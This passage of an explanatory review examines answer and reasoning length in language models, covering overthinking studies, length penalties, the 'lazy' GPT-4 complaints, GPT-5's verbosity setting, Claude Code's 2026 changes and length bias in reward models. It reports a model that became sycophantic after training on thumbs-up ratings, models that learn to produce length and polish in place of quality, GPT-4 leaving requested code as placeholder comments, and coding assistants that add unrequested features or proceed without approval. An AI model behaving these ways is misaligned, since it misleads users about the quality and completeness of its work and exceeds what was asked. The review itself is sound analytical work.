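| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Responses became 36% to 68% shorter. Fatemi and colleagues say that accuracy stayed the same or improved. This is true on average, but only because accuracy rose on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy fell slightly on all three math tests for both models.

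The researchers also found that wrong responses were much longer than right ones. On MATH-500, the smaller model's right responses averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, because hard problems take more work and produce more errors. A fairer test would compare right and wrong responses to the same problem.

### Overthinking

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure overthinking. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary ones. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, had the answer after 39 tokens but wrote 12 more solutions, including conversions to binary and Roman numerals, bringing the response to 901 tokens.

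They defined efficiency as the share of a response's tokens that the model needs to reach its first correct answer:

$$\xi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i\,\frac{\hat T_i}{T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the total number of tokens, $\hat T_i$ is the number up to the first correct answer, and $\sigma_i$ is 1 if the response contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For QwQ's sum, the efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3%.

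The table compares DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, with Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model.

| Problems | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | R1 accuracy | R1 tokens | R1 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school (ASDIV) | 95.6% | 166 | 97.1% | 845 | 45.9% |
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 92.6% | 220 | 96.4% | 1,056 | 48.9% |
| Competition (MATH500) | 75.4% | 553 | 96.4% | 2,704 | 51.0% |

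R1 used about five times as many tokens as Llama on every test. Its accuracy was 1.5 points higher on the easiest problems and 21 points higher on the hardest. The models differ in other ways too, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

When a reasoning model reached the right answer, its first solution was already correct in more than 92% of cases. But the efficiency measure relies on hindsight, because it counts every check that finds no error as waste, even though the first solution could have been wrong. *ROM* (2026) has the same problem, since it labels everything after the first correct solution as overthinking.

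Too much reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer. The researchers built the tasks to have this effect, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it is. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that open-weight models overthink math and science problems even when researchers don't force them to keep reasoning.

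A long response can also contain too little sustained thought. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 often abandoned promising approaches to hard problems too early. They switched approaches more often in wrong responses than in correct ones, which made the wrong responses longer.

Overthinking persists in more recent measurements. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six reasoning models, sampling 16 reasoning traces for each question and checking at intervals what answer the model would give if stopped there. Between 41% and 74% of the reasoning was redundant by this measure, depending on the model. The amount also varied considerably between traces from the same model on the same question.

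*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) points out that most of the evidence comes from math and science. This evidence is less informative about reasoning before writing a travel plan or a letter, where it is harder to tell when the model has done enough.

### When longer reasoning helps

The clearest evidence that longer reasoning helps comes from running the same model at different reasoning lengths. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, cites DeepSeek's results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. On AIME 2026, the average answer grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens.

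The benefit of longer reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), models that didn't use a separate reasoning phase scored between 81% and 97% on simple questions, so reasoning could add little. On the hard questions, they scored between 3.5% and 32%. *s1* (2025) reports 57% accuracy on AIME 2024 with 7,320 reasoning tokens, but also finds that accuracy eventually levels off as reasoning gets longer.

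Stronger models may be better at matching the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on 125 interactive visual puzzles and found that raising the effort setting helped only some of the models. Among ten models run at medium effort, the total amount of reasoning didn't separate strong models from weak ones. But the stronger models reasoned much longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones, while the weaker models reasoned almost as long on easy puzzles as on hard ones.

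### Penalties, budgets and effort settings

A flat penalty on every token would discourage useful reasoning on hard problems, so several methods penalize length only under certain conditions. *Walk Before You Run!* (2025) first trains a model for accuracy and then rewards brevity only on problems where every sampled response is correct. If any response is wrong, the model may still need the extra reasoning.

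The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes AutoThink, which lowers the reward for long correct responses and raises it for long incorrect ones. This deliberately creates the asymmetry that Liu and colleagues consider a flaw in GRPO. The rationale is that a model should keep reasoning when it hasn't found the right answer, which makes sense only if further reasoning sometimes leads to it.

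Developers can also shorten the reasoning after training. According to Fatemi and colleagues, the Kimi team trained its models with long reasoning to improve accuracy, then shortened the reasoning using methods such as merging models. Chen and colleagues instead trained QwQ on its own responses after removing most of the redundant solutions, which cut its output on MATH500 by 48.6% without reducing accuracy.

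Another approach is to let the user set a budget. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to follow a length limit in the prompt by rewarding it for both accuracy and keeping to the limit. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using this method on another reasoning model. Its developers added a maximum of between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens to each prompt. They first trained the model for about 300 steps to match the budget, then for about 100 steps to use fewer tokens where possible.

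*Exstill* lists effort settings from "none" to "max" for OpenAI's reasoning models and a similar thinking level for Google's Gemini. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open default to their highest setting. Someone who never changes the default may wait and pay for long reasoning on questions that don't need it. A lower default would save tokens on those questions but could reduce accuracy on hard ones.

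### How far the comparison with verbose answers goes

Answers and reasoning can both grow longer when training penalizes extra tokens too weakly. Researchers have removed a large share of the text from both with little loss in measured quality, so a model's output length after training is a poor guide to how much text it needs.

Extra reasoning differs from padding mainly because it can change the final answer. A model that checks a calculation may find a mistake and earn a reward it would otherwise have missed, whereas padding the egg recipe doesn't make the six-minute cooking time more accurate. Developers can also tell more easily how much reasoning is useful, at least in math, by shortening it and counting the correct answers.

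Dividing by length also has different effects in the two methods. In SimPO, it can reduce length bias by removing the advantage of having more tokens. In GRPO, a rule outside the model has already set the reward, and dividing by length changes how strongly that reward affects each token, which can create a length bias.

The two kinds of growth can also occur in the same model. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues combined rule-based rewards with reward models for general requests. They scored helpfulness only on the final summary and trained the helpfulness reward model on data in which preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths. These choices keep a preference for long text from directly lengthening the reasoning, but reasoning can still grow under such a reward, as it did in Nemotron 3 Nano.

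## Swings between verbose and terse releases

When a company updates a chatbot, it may change the training, the system prompt and which model answers, all at once. Users often notice that answers have become longer or shorter, but they can't see which change was responsible. In a few cases since 2023, users' reports can be compared with the developer's statements and with measurements.

### The "lazy" GPT-4

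In late 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. Programmers in particular said that it replaced code they had asked for with comments such as "implement method here". Other users got answers that were too long. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, describes Reddit users who asked for a short summary and got an essay, and one who asked for three or four sentences at most and got ten.

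People used "lazy" to describe both terse answers, which are short but may do everything the user asked, and incomplete answers, which leave part of the task undone however long they are. Making a model's answers longer won't help if it writes a page of explanation around an empty function.

OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints in December, saying it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". In further posts, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, it said that only some prompts might be affected. It also said that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles.

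Users could still have been right, because GPT-4 Turbo could have been lazier than the older model from the start. It had only come out that November, and by late January it was handling over 70% of the requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 API customers.

### Counting the missing code

Paul Gauthier, who develops the open-source coding tool Aider, built a test of whether models leave out code. In each of its 89 tasks, a model must move a function out of a large block of Python code, essentially by cutting and pasting. The model passes only if the moved function is about as large as the original, so it fails if it replaces the code with a comment.

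In *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, Gauthier reports that GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks with Aider's original edit format and wrote lazy comments in 12 of them. When it wrote its edits as unified diffs, a standard notation for changes to code, the score rose to 61% and lazy comments appeared in only four tasks. Because the model passed about 36 more tasks but only eight fewer had lazy comments, most of the gain probably came from something else, such as fewer botched edits, so the score doesn't measure laziness alone.

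GPT-4's June 2023 version passed 26% of the tasks with the original format, even though 28% of the files were too long for it to process, which gives the complaints some support. With unified diffs, the two models scored about the same.

Gauthier also tried popular remedies, such as telling the model that the user had no hands or would tip $2,000. They lowered the scores.

In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce laziness, which the company described as cases where the model doesn't complete a task. The announcement included no figures. In early February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy".

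Gauthier's tests didn't confirm the improvement. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the January version did better than November's with the original edit format but worse with unified diffs. On Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, the scores with unified diffs are 50.6% for the November version, 33.7% for January's and 34.1% for April's. Formatting errors probably don't explain the January version's lower score, because it followed the edit format 47% of the time and November's did so 39% of the time.

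A gap of 17 points on 89 tasks is larger than chance would usually produce. However, the November version scored 61% in Gauthier's first report, so the same model can shift by 10 points with the same edit format. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) calls the April version the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models by a significant margin, but on the leaderboard that version is level with the January one. On a separate set of ordinary coding exercises, the April version scored 62%, against 63% to 66% for earlier GPT-4 models.

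### The winter break

Some users suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a product manager, tested this with a single coding prompt and two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December. He generated 477 answers for each date and, in a post quoted by Willison, reported average lengths of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. By his t-test, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

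DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo of Harvard objected that answer lengths aren't normally distributed, as a t-test assumes, and found no difference with a more suitable test. The objection is weak because averages of 477 lengths are close to normally distributed anyway. His null result matters more, but only if his sample was large enough. Lynch's figures imply that a replication would need about 140 answers per date to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. CIO Dive also reported that some users had trouble reproducing the effect.

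Even if the difference was real, the date's connection with winter may not have caused it. Lynch used one task and two dates, and other small changes to a system prompt might also alter the length by 5%. Testing all twelve months on many prompts would show whether answers get shorter toward the holidays. Lynch measured length, not completeness, so his result can't explain why code was missing.

### What a thumbs-up rewards

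OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. It shows what can go wrong when a company trains on users' immediate reactions, though the problem in this case wasn't length.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, though each had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

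Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The user test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had been trained to optimize. A person who rates an answer right away can say whether it was pleasant to read, but not whether the advice worked. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

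The same weakness could affect length. A user may approve of a thorough-looking answer and only later find it hard to use, or approve of a quick one and later find that it left out a step. OpenAI published no figures on how the update changed the length of answers, so it's unclear from this case whether thumbs ratings make answers longer or shorter.

### GPT-5's verbosity setting

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model in August 2025, many users complained that its answers were short and cold. These complaints don't show how much shorter the answers were, or whether users missed the extra information or the friendlier tone.

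OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting on the day of the launch, so the setting wasn't a response to those complaints. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes three levels: low, medium (the default) and high. Developers choose the level through the API. Explicit instructions take precedence, so a request for five paragraphs should produce five at any level, though their length may vary.

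OpenAI's example is the question of why the sky is blue. The low-verbosity answer is one paragraph that explains the scattering of light, why the sky isn't violet and why sunsets are red. The high-verbosity answer is about three times as long and covers the same points under separate headings. It adds haze, polarized sunglasses, the sky on Mars and what the sky would look like without an atmosphere.

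OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, a guide for programmers, gives token counts for two requests to the smaller GPT-5 mini.

| Request | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem about a boy and his first dog | 560 | 849 | 1,288 |
| A program that sorts a million random numbers | 575 | 943 | 2,381 |

The guide concludes that the setting reliably changes length while preserving correctness, but it shows only one output for each combination. The token counts probably also include hidden reasoning, since the program printed for the low setting is far too short to fill 575 tokens. The table therefore doesn't show how much the visible text grew.

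At high verbosity, the model gave the sorting program command-line options, a second sorting method that relies on another software package, and instructions for both, none of which were in the request. In this example, the setting changed what the model built as well as how much it explained.

### Coding assistants that do too much

By 2026, some programmers had the opposite complaint from the one made in 2023. Willison (2026) quotes the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who argues that language models lack "the virtue of laziness". He says people look for simple designs because they don't want to spend their own time on complicated ones, while a model has no such incentive and will make systems larger instead of better. Cantrill bases this argument on experience, not measurement.

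Training could encourage models to add surplus features. A reward that depends only on whether the code passes its tests doesn't penalize extra features as long as they work. Developers may also want a model that does more on its own. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved by becoming more proactive about finishing ambitious tasks without waiting for the user's approval.

A model can leave out required code and add unwanted features in the same answer, so counting lines would miss both faults. Gauthier's test catches missing code by comparing the moved function with the original. A test for unwanted features would need a definition of what the request covered.

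### Claude Code in 2026

The best-documented swing involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. After weeks of complaints about its quality, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced the complaints to three product changes. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, and later that month a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The third change was an attempt to make answers shorter.

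Anthropic calls Opus 4.7, which it released that April, "quite verbose" and says this makes the model smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens. To limit the length, the company added a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail.

Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm. After the launch, it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The company withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

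A drop on one evaluation among several could be partly due to chance, but it appeared in both models, which makes that less likely. Anthropic also says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. The model may use the text between steps to plan, in which case the word limit reduced its reasoning as well as its explanations. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty similarly lowered one test score and left another unchanged.

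Anthropic doesn't report how long responses were with and without the instruction, or whether users liked the shorter ones.

### What could cause a swing

Several explanations could fit the same complaints, but each calls for different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| A correction for length overshot | Answers from models trained with and without the correction |
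| The system prompt changed | The same model's answers with the old and new prompts |
| A router sent more requests to a terser model | Records of which model answered each request |
| The company wanted to cut costs | Internal records of why it made the change |
| Users came to expect more | Blind ratings of old and new answers to the same prompts |
| Dissatisfied users were more likely to post | A random sample of conversations from before and after |

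Only the Claude Code case has public evidence of this kind, because Anthropic tested the same models with and without individual lines of the prompt. In the GPT-4 case, ChatGPT's system prompt can't be the whole explanation for the missing code, because the problem also appeared in Aider, which used the API with its own instructions.

Overcorrection is a plausible explanation, since some newer reward models penalize even correct answers for being long, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't report it in any of these cases. Chance differences between training runs, which OpenAI mentioned in 2023, would be harder to rule out because a developer would have to repeat the training several times and compare the results.

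GPT-5 in ChatGPT uses a router to choose between reasoning and non-reasoning models. A change to the router could therefore alter the typical answer even if the models stayed the same. Someone testing a single model through the API would not see that change.

Cost is a popular explanation. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* suggested that a lazier chatbot might save OpenAI money, and The Decoder mentioned a conjecture that GPT-4 Turbo had lost some ability when OpenAI made it cheaper to run. But API customers pay for each token, so shorter answers reduce OpenAI's revenue there as well as its costs. An incomplete answer may also lead to a second request. Savings do influence some decisions. Anthropic, for example, lowered the default effort partly to reduce delays and help users stay within their usage limits.

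When OpenAI acknowledged the complaints about GPT-4, one person asked in reply whether users now expected more or were trying a wider range of tasks. Selective reporting could also make a model seem to get worse when it hasn't. Suppose 5% of a model's coding answers have always been incomplete. A user who makes ten requests has about a 1% chance of getting at least three incomplete answers. Among a million users, that would happen to more than 11,000, and some of them would post about it.

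The Claude Code episode shows the risk of dismissing complaints on these grounds. Anthropic at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and it did not reproduce the problems in its staff's own use or in its evaluations. But the complaints were "grounded in real problems", as Willison (2026) noted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The three changes had affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent.

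Outsiders can rule out some explanations by running the same prompts on dated versions of a model, as Gauthier did. This works only while the developer keeps the old versions available, and it doesn't reproduce everything that happens inside a chat product.

### Why one default can't suit everyone

Two people can ask the same question and need answers of different lengths. Someone boiling an egg wants only the cooking time, while someone writing a cookbook may also want the reasons behind it. The wording of the question doesn't show which person is asking. If 70% of users prefer the short answer, a short default still disappoints the other 30%, and a medium-length answer might disappoint nearly everyone.

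GPT-5's verbosity setting helps only people who know about it and can change it. Developers can set it for their applications, but the people reading the answers may have no control over it. Readers can ask for a shorter answer, but models don't always comply, as with the Reddit user who got ten sentences instead of four.

Many people also leave settings alone. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, it added startup notices and a visible selector to remind users they could change it, but most kept medium. Some may have been satisfied, while others may not have noticed or understood the choice. Anthropic eventually restored the higher default in response to complaints. The setting controlled reasoning effort, not answer length, but users could easily leave a verbosity setting alone too, and the company would then still be choosing the length for most of them.

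A single setting also applies to every request, however simple or complex. A model could instead learn from requests such as "shorter, please" and remember when each user makes them. OpenAI promised more personalization after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. But it reported that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user had made the sycophancy worse, so a model that adapts to each person's taste in length might also agree with them more.

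## When length and polish are real quality

A developer has to know why people chose a chatbot's longer answers before making its answers shorter. People may have chosen them because longer answers usually contain more of what they asked for, and because clear structure and a lively tone are worth having. Or they may have treated length and polish as signs of quality, and a model can learn to produce both without the quality.

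### The case for length and style

People often dislike short answers when they haven't asked for them. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval questions twice, once briefly, with only the most crucial points, and once in comprehensive detail. Twenty-five people who work in technology and know language models well compared both versions with GPT-4's ordinary answers. They chose the brief answers 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%. GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose the brief answers more often than people did, 16.0% of the time.

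This supports the claim that, in ordinary use, longer answers are usually fuller and readers notice what is missing from short ones. It doesn't show that people like length for its own sake, because the brief answers left things out.

Lambert defends style as well as length. He argues that style is a lasting source of human value and is bound up with the information itself, in reply to critics who used to dismiss RLHF as "just style transfer". For example, new books can become bestsellers by retelling familiar stories. In *Style and information*, the print version of his chapter published by Manning, he uses "chattiness" to cover longer answers, heavy markdown, emoji and bulleted lists. He attributes the Llama 3 Instruct models' high scores on Chatbot Arena to their more fun personality, and argues that making a model more fun is "delivered value".

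This argument works best for entertainment, where the reader's first reaction is most of what matters. A joke succeeds if it makes somebody laugh. Readers may also enjoy a cheerful tone in instructions for changing a tire, but we learn little from their votes for it about whether the instructions work.

Even some researchers who try to remove the effect of length on rewards think it may deserve some influence. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, which describes the curve-fitting method FiMi-RM mentioned earlier, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero. Thorough explanations with supporting evidence tend to be longer, and users sometimes ask for long answers.

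### Training on the longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Long Is More for Alignment* that length can help to pick out useful training examples. They started with Alpaca, 52,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and kept only the 1,000 examples with the longest answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on LIMA, 1,000 examples that other researchers had selected or written by hand. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers won 46.3% of the comparisons, lost 28.3% and tied the rest.

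The judge's bias toward long answers can't easily explain this, because the two models wrote answers of similar length. The researchers also forced a model trained on all of Alpaca to write at least 150 tokens before stopping. This made its answers about as long, but GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the longest answers. The forced answers were easy to beat, however, since text a model adds past its usual stopping point is likely to be filler.

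People also preferred the model trained on Alpaca's longest answers to the one trained on the whole dataset, in 71.0% of 425 comparisons. The researchers had told them to ignore length, but that may be hard to do. On AlpacaEval, the preferred model's answers were about three times as long as the other model's.

The models ranked differently on tests of knowledge and reasoning than they did when GPT-4 judged them. Training on LIMA raised Llama 2's average score from 53.1% to 55.9%, while training on the longest Alpaca answers raised it by only about one point. After GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote those answers, the model trained on them passed LIMA, with 56.4%. The rewriting also nearly doubled the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 3.2% to 6.0%, while its own answers became slightly shorter. Length was therefore useful for choosing examples, but something else in them mattered more, and the researchers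 acknowledge that length alone isn't sufficient. Some of the higher win rate may come from formatting, since the rewriting prompt suggested adding bullet points.

### The case that length is a proxy

The opposing case rests on the earlier experiments that held content nearly fixed, where fuller answers can't explain much of the preference. Several automated judges still favored padded or bolded versions, and in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, reward models chose padded answers far more often than people did. People are susceptible too. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

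Hu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 and people judged answers to a question about whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose a deliberately wordy answer of more than 575 words, while people chose a much shorter one. This is only one example, selected by the researchers, but it shows how a judge can reward elaboration that a simple question doesn't need.

Length can also stop being a reliable sign of content once a model is rewarded for it, as Shen and colleagues argued. So one could accept that raters had good reasons for choosing longer answers and still object to rewarding a model for length.

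### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues try to separate the two influences by dividing an answer's quality, as a judge $e$ sees it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $z$ is the answer. $D$, or desirability, is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, but by definition not on length. $H$, or information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable one thing is when another is known.

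To test desirability, researchers had GPT-4 write answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping the information mass close to that of its ordinary answers. All of these won less than half the time. So did an ordinary answer pasted three times, which added length but no new information. To test information mass, the researchers compared brief, ordinary and detailed answers, and found that the win rate rose with the amount of information.

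The second test doesn't isolate the effect of information, because the detailed answers were also longer and could have differed in organization or tone. The pasted answer is better evidence that length alone isn't enough, but GPT-4 had already proved good at spotting plain repetition. Padding with new wording could raise the entropy without adding useful information.

The researchers also had GPT-4 write answers in five ranges of length and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words.

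| Average words | Entropy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 414 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 435 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 447 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 456 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Information mass kept rising in the last row, but the win rate fell. Hu and colleagues attribute this to very long answers becoming less desirable. That is sensible, but they don't measure desirability separately here, so a fall in desirability could account for any result that information mass doesn't predict. The formula is more useful as a way to organize the question than as a tested law.

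### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues used this idea to build AdapAlpaca, the length-matched alternative to length-controlled AlpacaEval. It has five GPT-4 reference answers to each question, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compares the model's answer with the reference in the same range.

The table shows how often people and GPT-4 preferred each kind of GPT-4 answer. "Enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together.

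| Answers | People, ordinary reference | People, matched reference | GPT-4, matched reference | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

Hu and colleagues criticize length-controlled AlpacaEval because its scores are far from people's choices in the first column. This comparison is unfair because the metric is meant to estimate the result at equal length, and the answers people compared in that column had different lengths. The second column is a better standard, and measured against it, the length-controlled rates are off by 2 to 10 points and AdapAlpaca's by about one.

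Matching answers by length removed only part of the advantage of the detailed and enhanced ones, so people liked something about them besides their length. The brief answers still lost most comparisons, but within a range of 200 words, one answer can be several times as long as the other.

Hu and colleagues also ran both benchmarks on Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. The training made answers about 40% longer. Win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for the three model sizes on AlpacaEval, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. Because the benchmarks use different reference answers, comparing these gains only roughly separates the effect of length from other effects, but it suggests that most of the gain didn't depend on the extra length.

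### The same scores for information and padding

Suppose a driver asks how to change a flat tire. A complete answer has four steps: loosen the nuts while the wheel is on the ground, jack up the car, swap the wheels, then lower the car and tighten the nuts. Raters score three answers as follows.

| Words | Score | Score after removing length | Steps covered, case 1 | Steps covered, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
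| 40 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 80 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The score rises by 0.05 points per word, so a regression that removes this trend gives all three answers the same score.

In case 1, the raters gave a point for each step, and the correction removes all the credit the complete answer deserved. In case 2, every answer covers the same two steps, and the longer ones add remarks about how frustrating a flat tire can be. The raters rewarded this padding, so the correction is right to remove the difference in scores. The regression can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the word counts and scores, which are identical.

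It would help to add a fourth answer that has 80 words but only two steps. Raters who care about steps would give it 2 points, and raters who care about length would give it 4. If it gets 2, the estimated trend falls to about 0.023 points per word. After the correction, the complete answer ranks first again, but it leads the 40-word answer by only 1.1 points instead of 2. A length correction therefore penalizes useful detail less when the data also contain long answers with little content.

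### When raters choose the longer answer

Reward models corrected for length make more errors when raters preferred the longer answer. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* by splitting WebGPT comparisons into pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer and the rest. The table compares an ordinary reward model, the two corrections they tested, and their own adaptive version, which weights length according to the prompt.

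| Reward model | Errors when the shorter answer won | Errors on other pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 19% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | 37% | 44% | 59.1% |
| Separate scores | 39% | 45% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 47% | 30% | 63.2% |

The adaptive model combines its quality and length scores as

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

where $w(x)$ is the weight it gives to length for prompt $x$.

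Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-sensitive" and treat the preference for length in them as legitimate. But the label only means that the preferred answer wasn't the shorter one. Some raters may have chosen it for its content and others because it looked thorough. A reward model that relies less on length will probably make more errors on these pairs, even if it has become better at ignoring padding.

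The trained policies provide some evidence that the label reflects a real difference between prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy from the separate-scores model did worse than the ordinary policy on length-sensitive prompts (26% wins, 40% losses) and better on the others (30% wins, 22% losses). The adaptive policy won more often than it lost on both kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's own preference for length may have contributed to the separate-scores policy's result on length-sensitive prompts.

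The ordinary reward model's error rates imply that raters preferred the longer answer in about 59% of pairs. If so, the ordinary model chose the longer answer about 74% of the time, the two corrected models about 48% and the adaptive one about 60%. A similar calculation for FiMi-RM, using one of its two base models, gives about 65% before the correction and 57% after, compared with 58% for the raters. The adaptive model and the corrected FiMi-RM both ended up close to the raters' rate. Whether that rate is right depends on why the raters preferred longer answers.

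The adaptive method was more accurate than both other corrections in all five settings that Bu and colleagues tested, but more accurate than the ordinary reward model in only two. They also found that a strong length bias doesn't appear with every model and dataset.

### What else changes when answers get shorter

Asking for brevity can also change how an answer comes across. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, prompted GPT-5-mini and two smaller models to reply in one of 12 styles, such as concise, friendly or expert. An LLM judge, Qwen3-8B, compared each reply with one written without a style instruction and picked the one that showed more of a given quality.

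Replies written to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Asking for expertise usually made replies longer, but the judge rated them more efficient 66.0% of the time, so its standard for efficiency evidently wasn't the same as brevity.

When Cho and colleagues told Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its win rate on expertise recovered from 28% to 71%, but its win rate on concision fell from 81% to 48%. Adjusting the model's internal activations to add expertise lowered the concision win rate further, to 37%. They suggest that sounding expert takes a minimum number of words.

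That may be true, because reasons and exceptions take space. But the study measured how expert a reply seemed to a small language model, not whether it was correct. If that model takes length as a sign of expertise, the result is another case of length bias. The study also used single replies to existing conversations, with no real users. GPT-5-mini showed only weak side effects on task-oriented requests, so the conflict may be smaller in more capable models.

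### Testing what readers can do

A better test would also measure how well drivers do after they choose a set of instructions. If longer instructions help, more drivers should get the wheel back on safely. If the extra words only look helpful, drivers should prefer the longer version but do no better with it.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared which plans people preferred with which plans helped them. In the study, 126 people used step-by-step plans from language models to answer 300 multi-step questions, and also said which plans they preferred. The researchers collected 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan and 5,584 comparisons between plans. Neither people's preferences nor models' preferences accurately predicted which plans helped. Personal taste didn't explain this, since people were about as successful with plans they disliked as with plans they liked.

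The study also complicates the usual account of length bias, because brevity was strongly linked to preference but didn't predict success. People who have to follow a plan may like a short one for its looks, and raters may like a long answer for the same reason. A developer who favored short answers instead of long ones could therefore repeat the mistake.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) measured task success across several simulated conversations based on the same instruction. Performance was generally worse in conversations where the assistant wrote longer replies, although on one task, called Actions, the shortest replies hurt performance. The researchers suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which cause confusion in later turns. A model may also write more once it has gone wrong.

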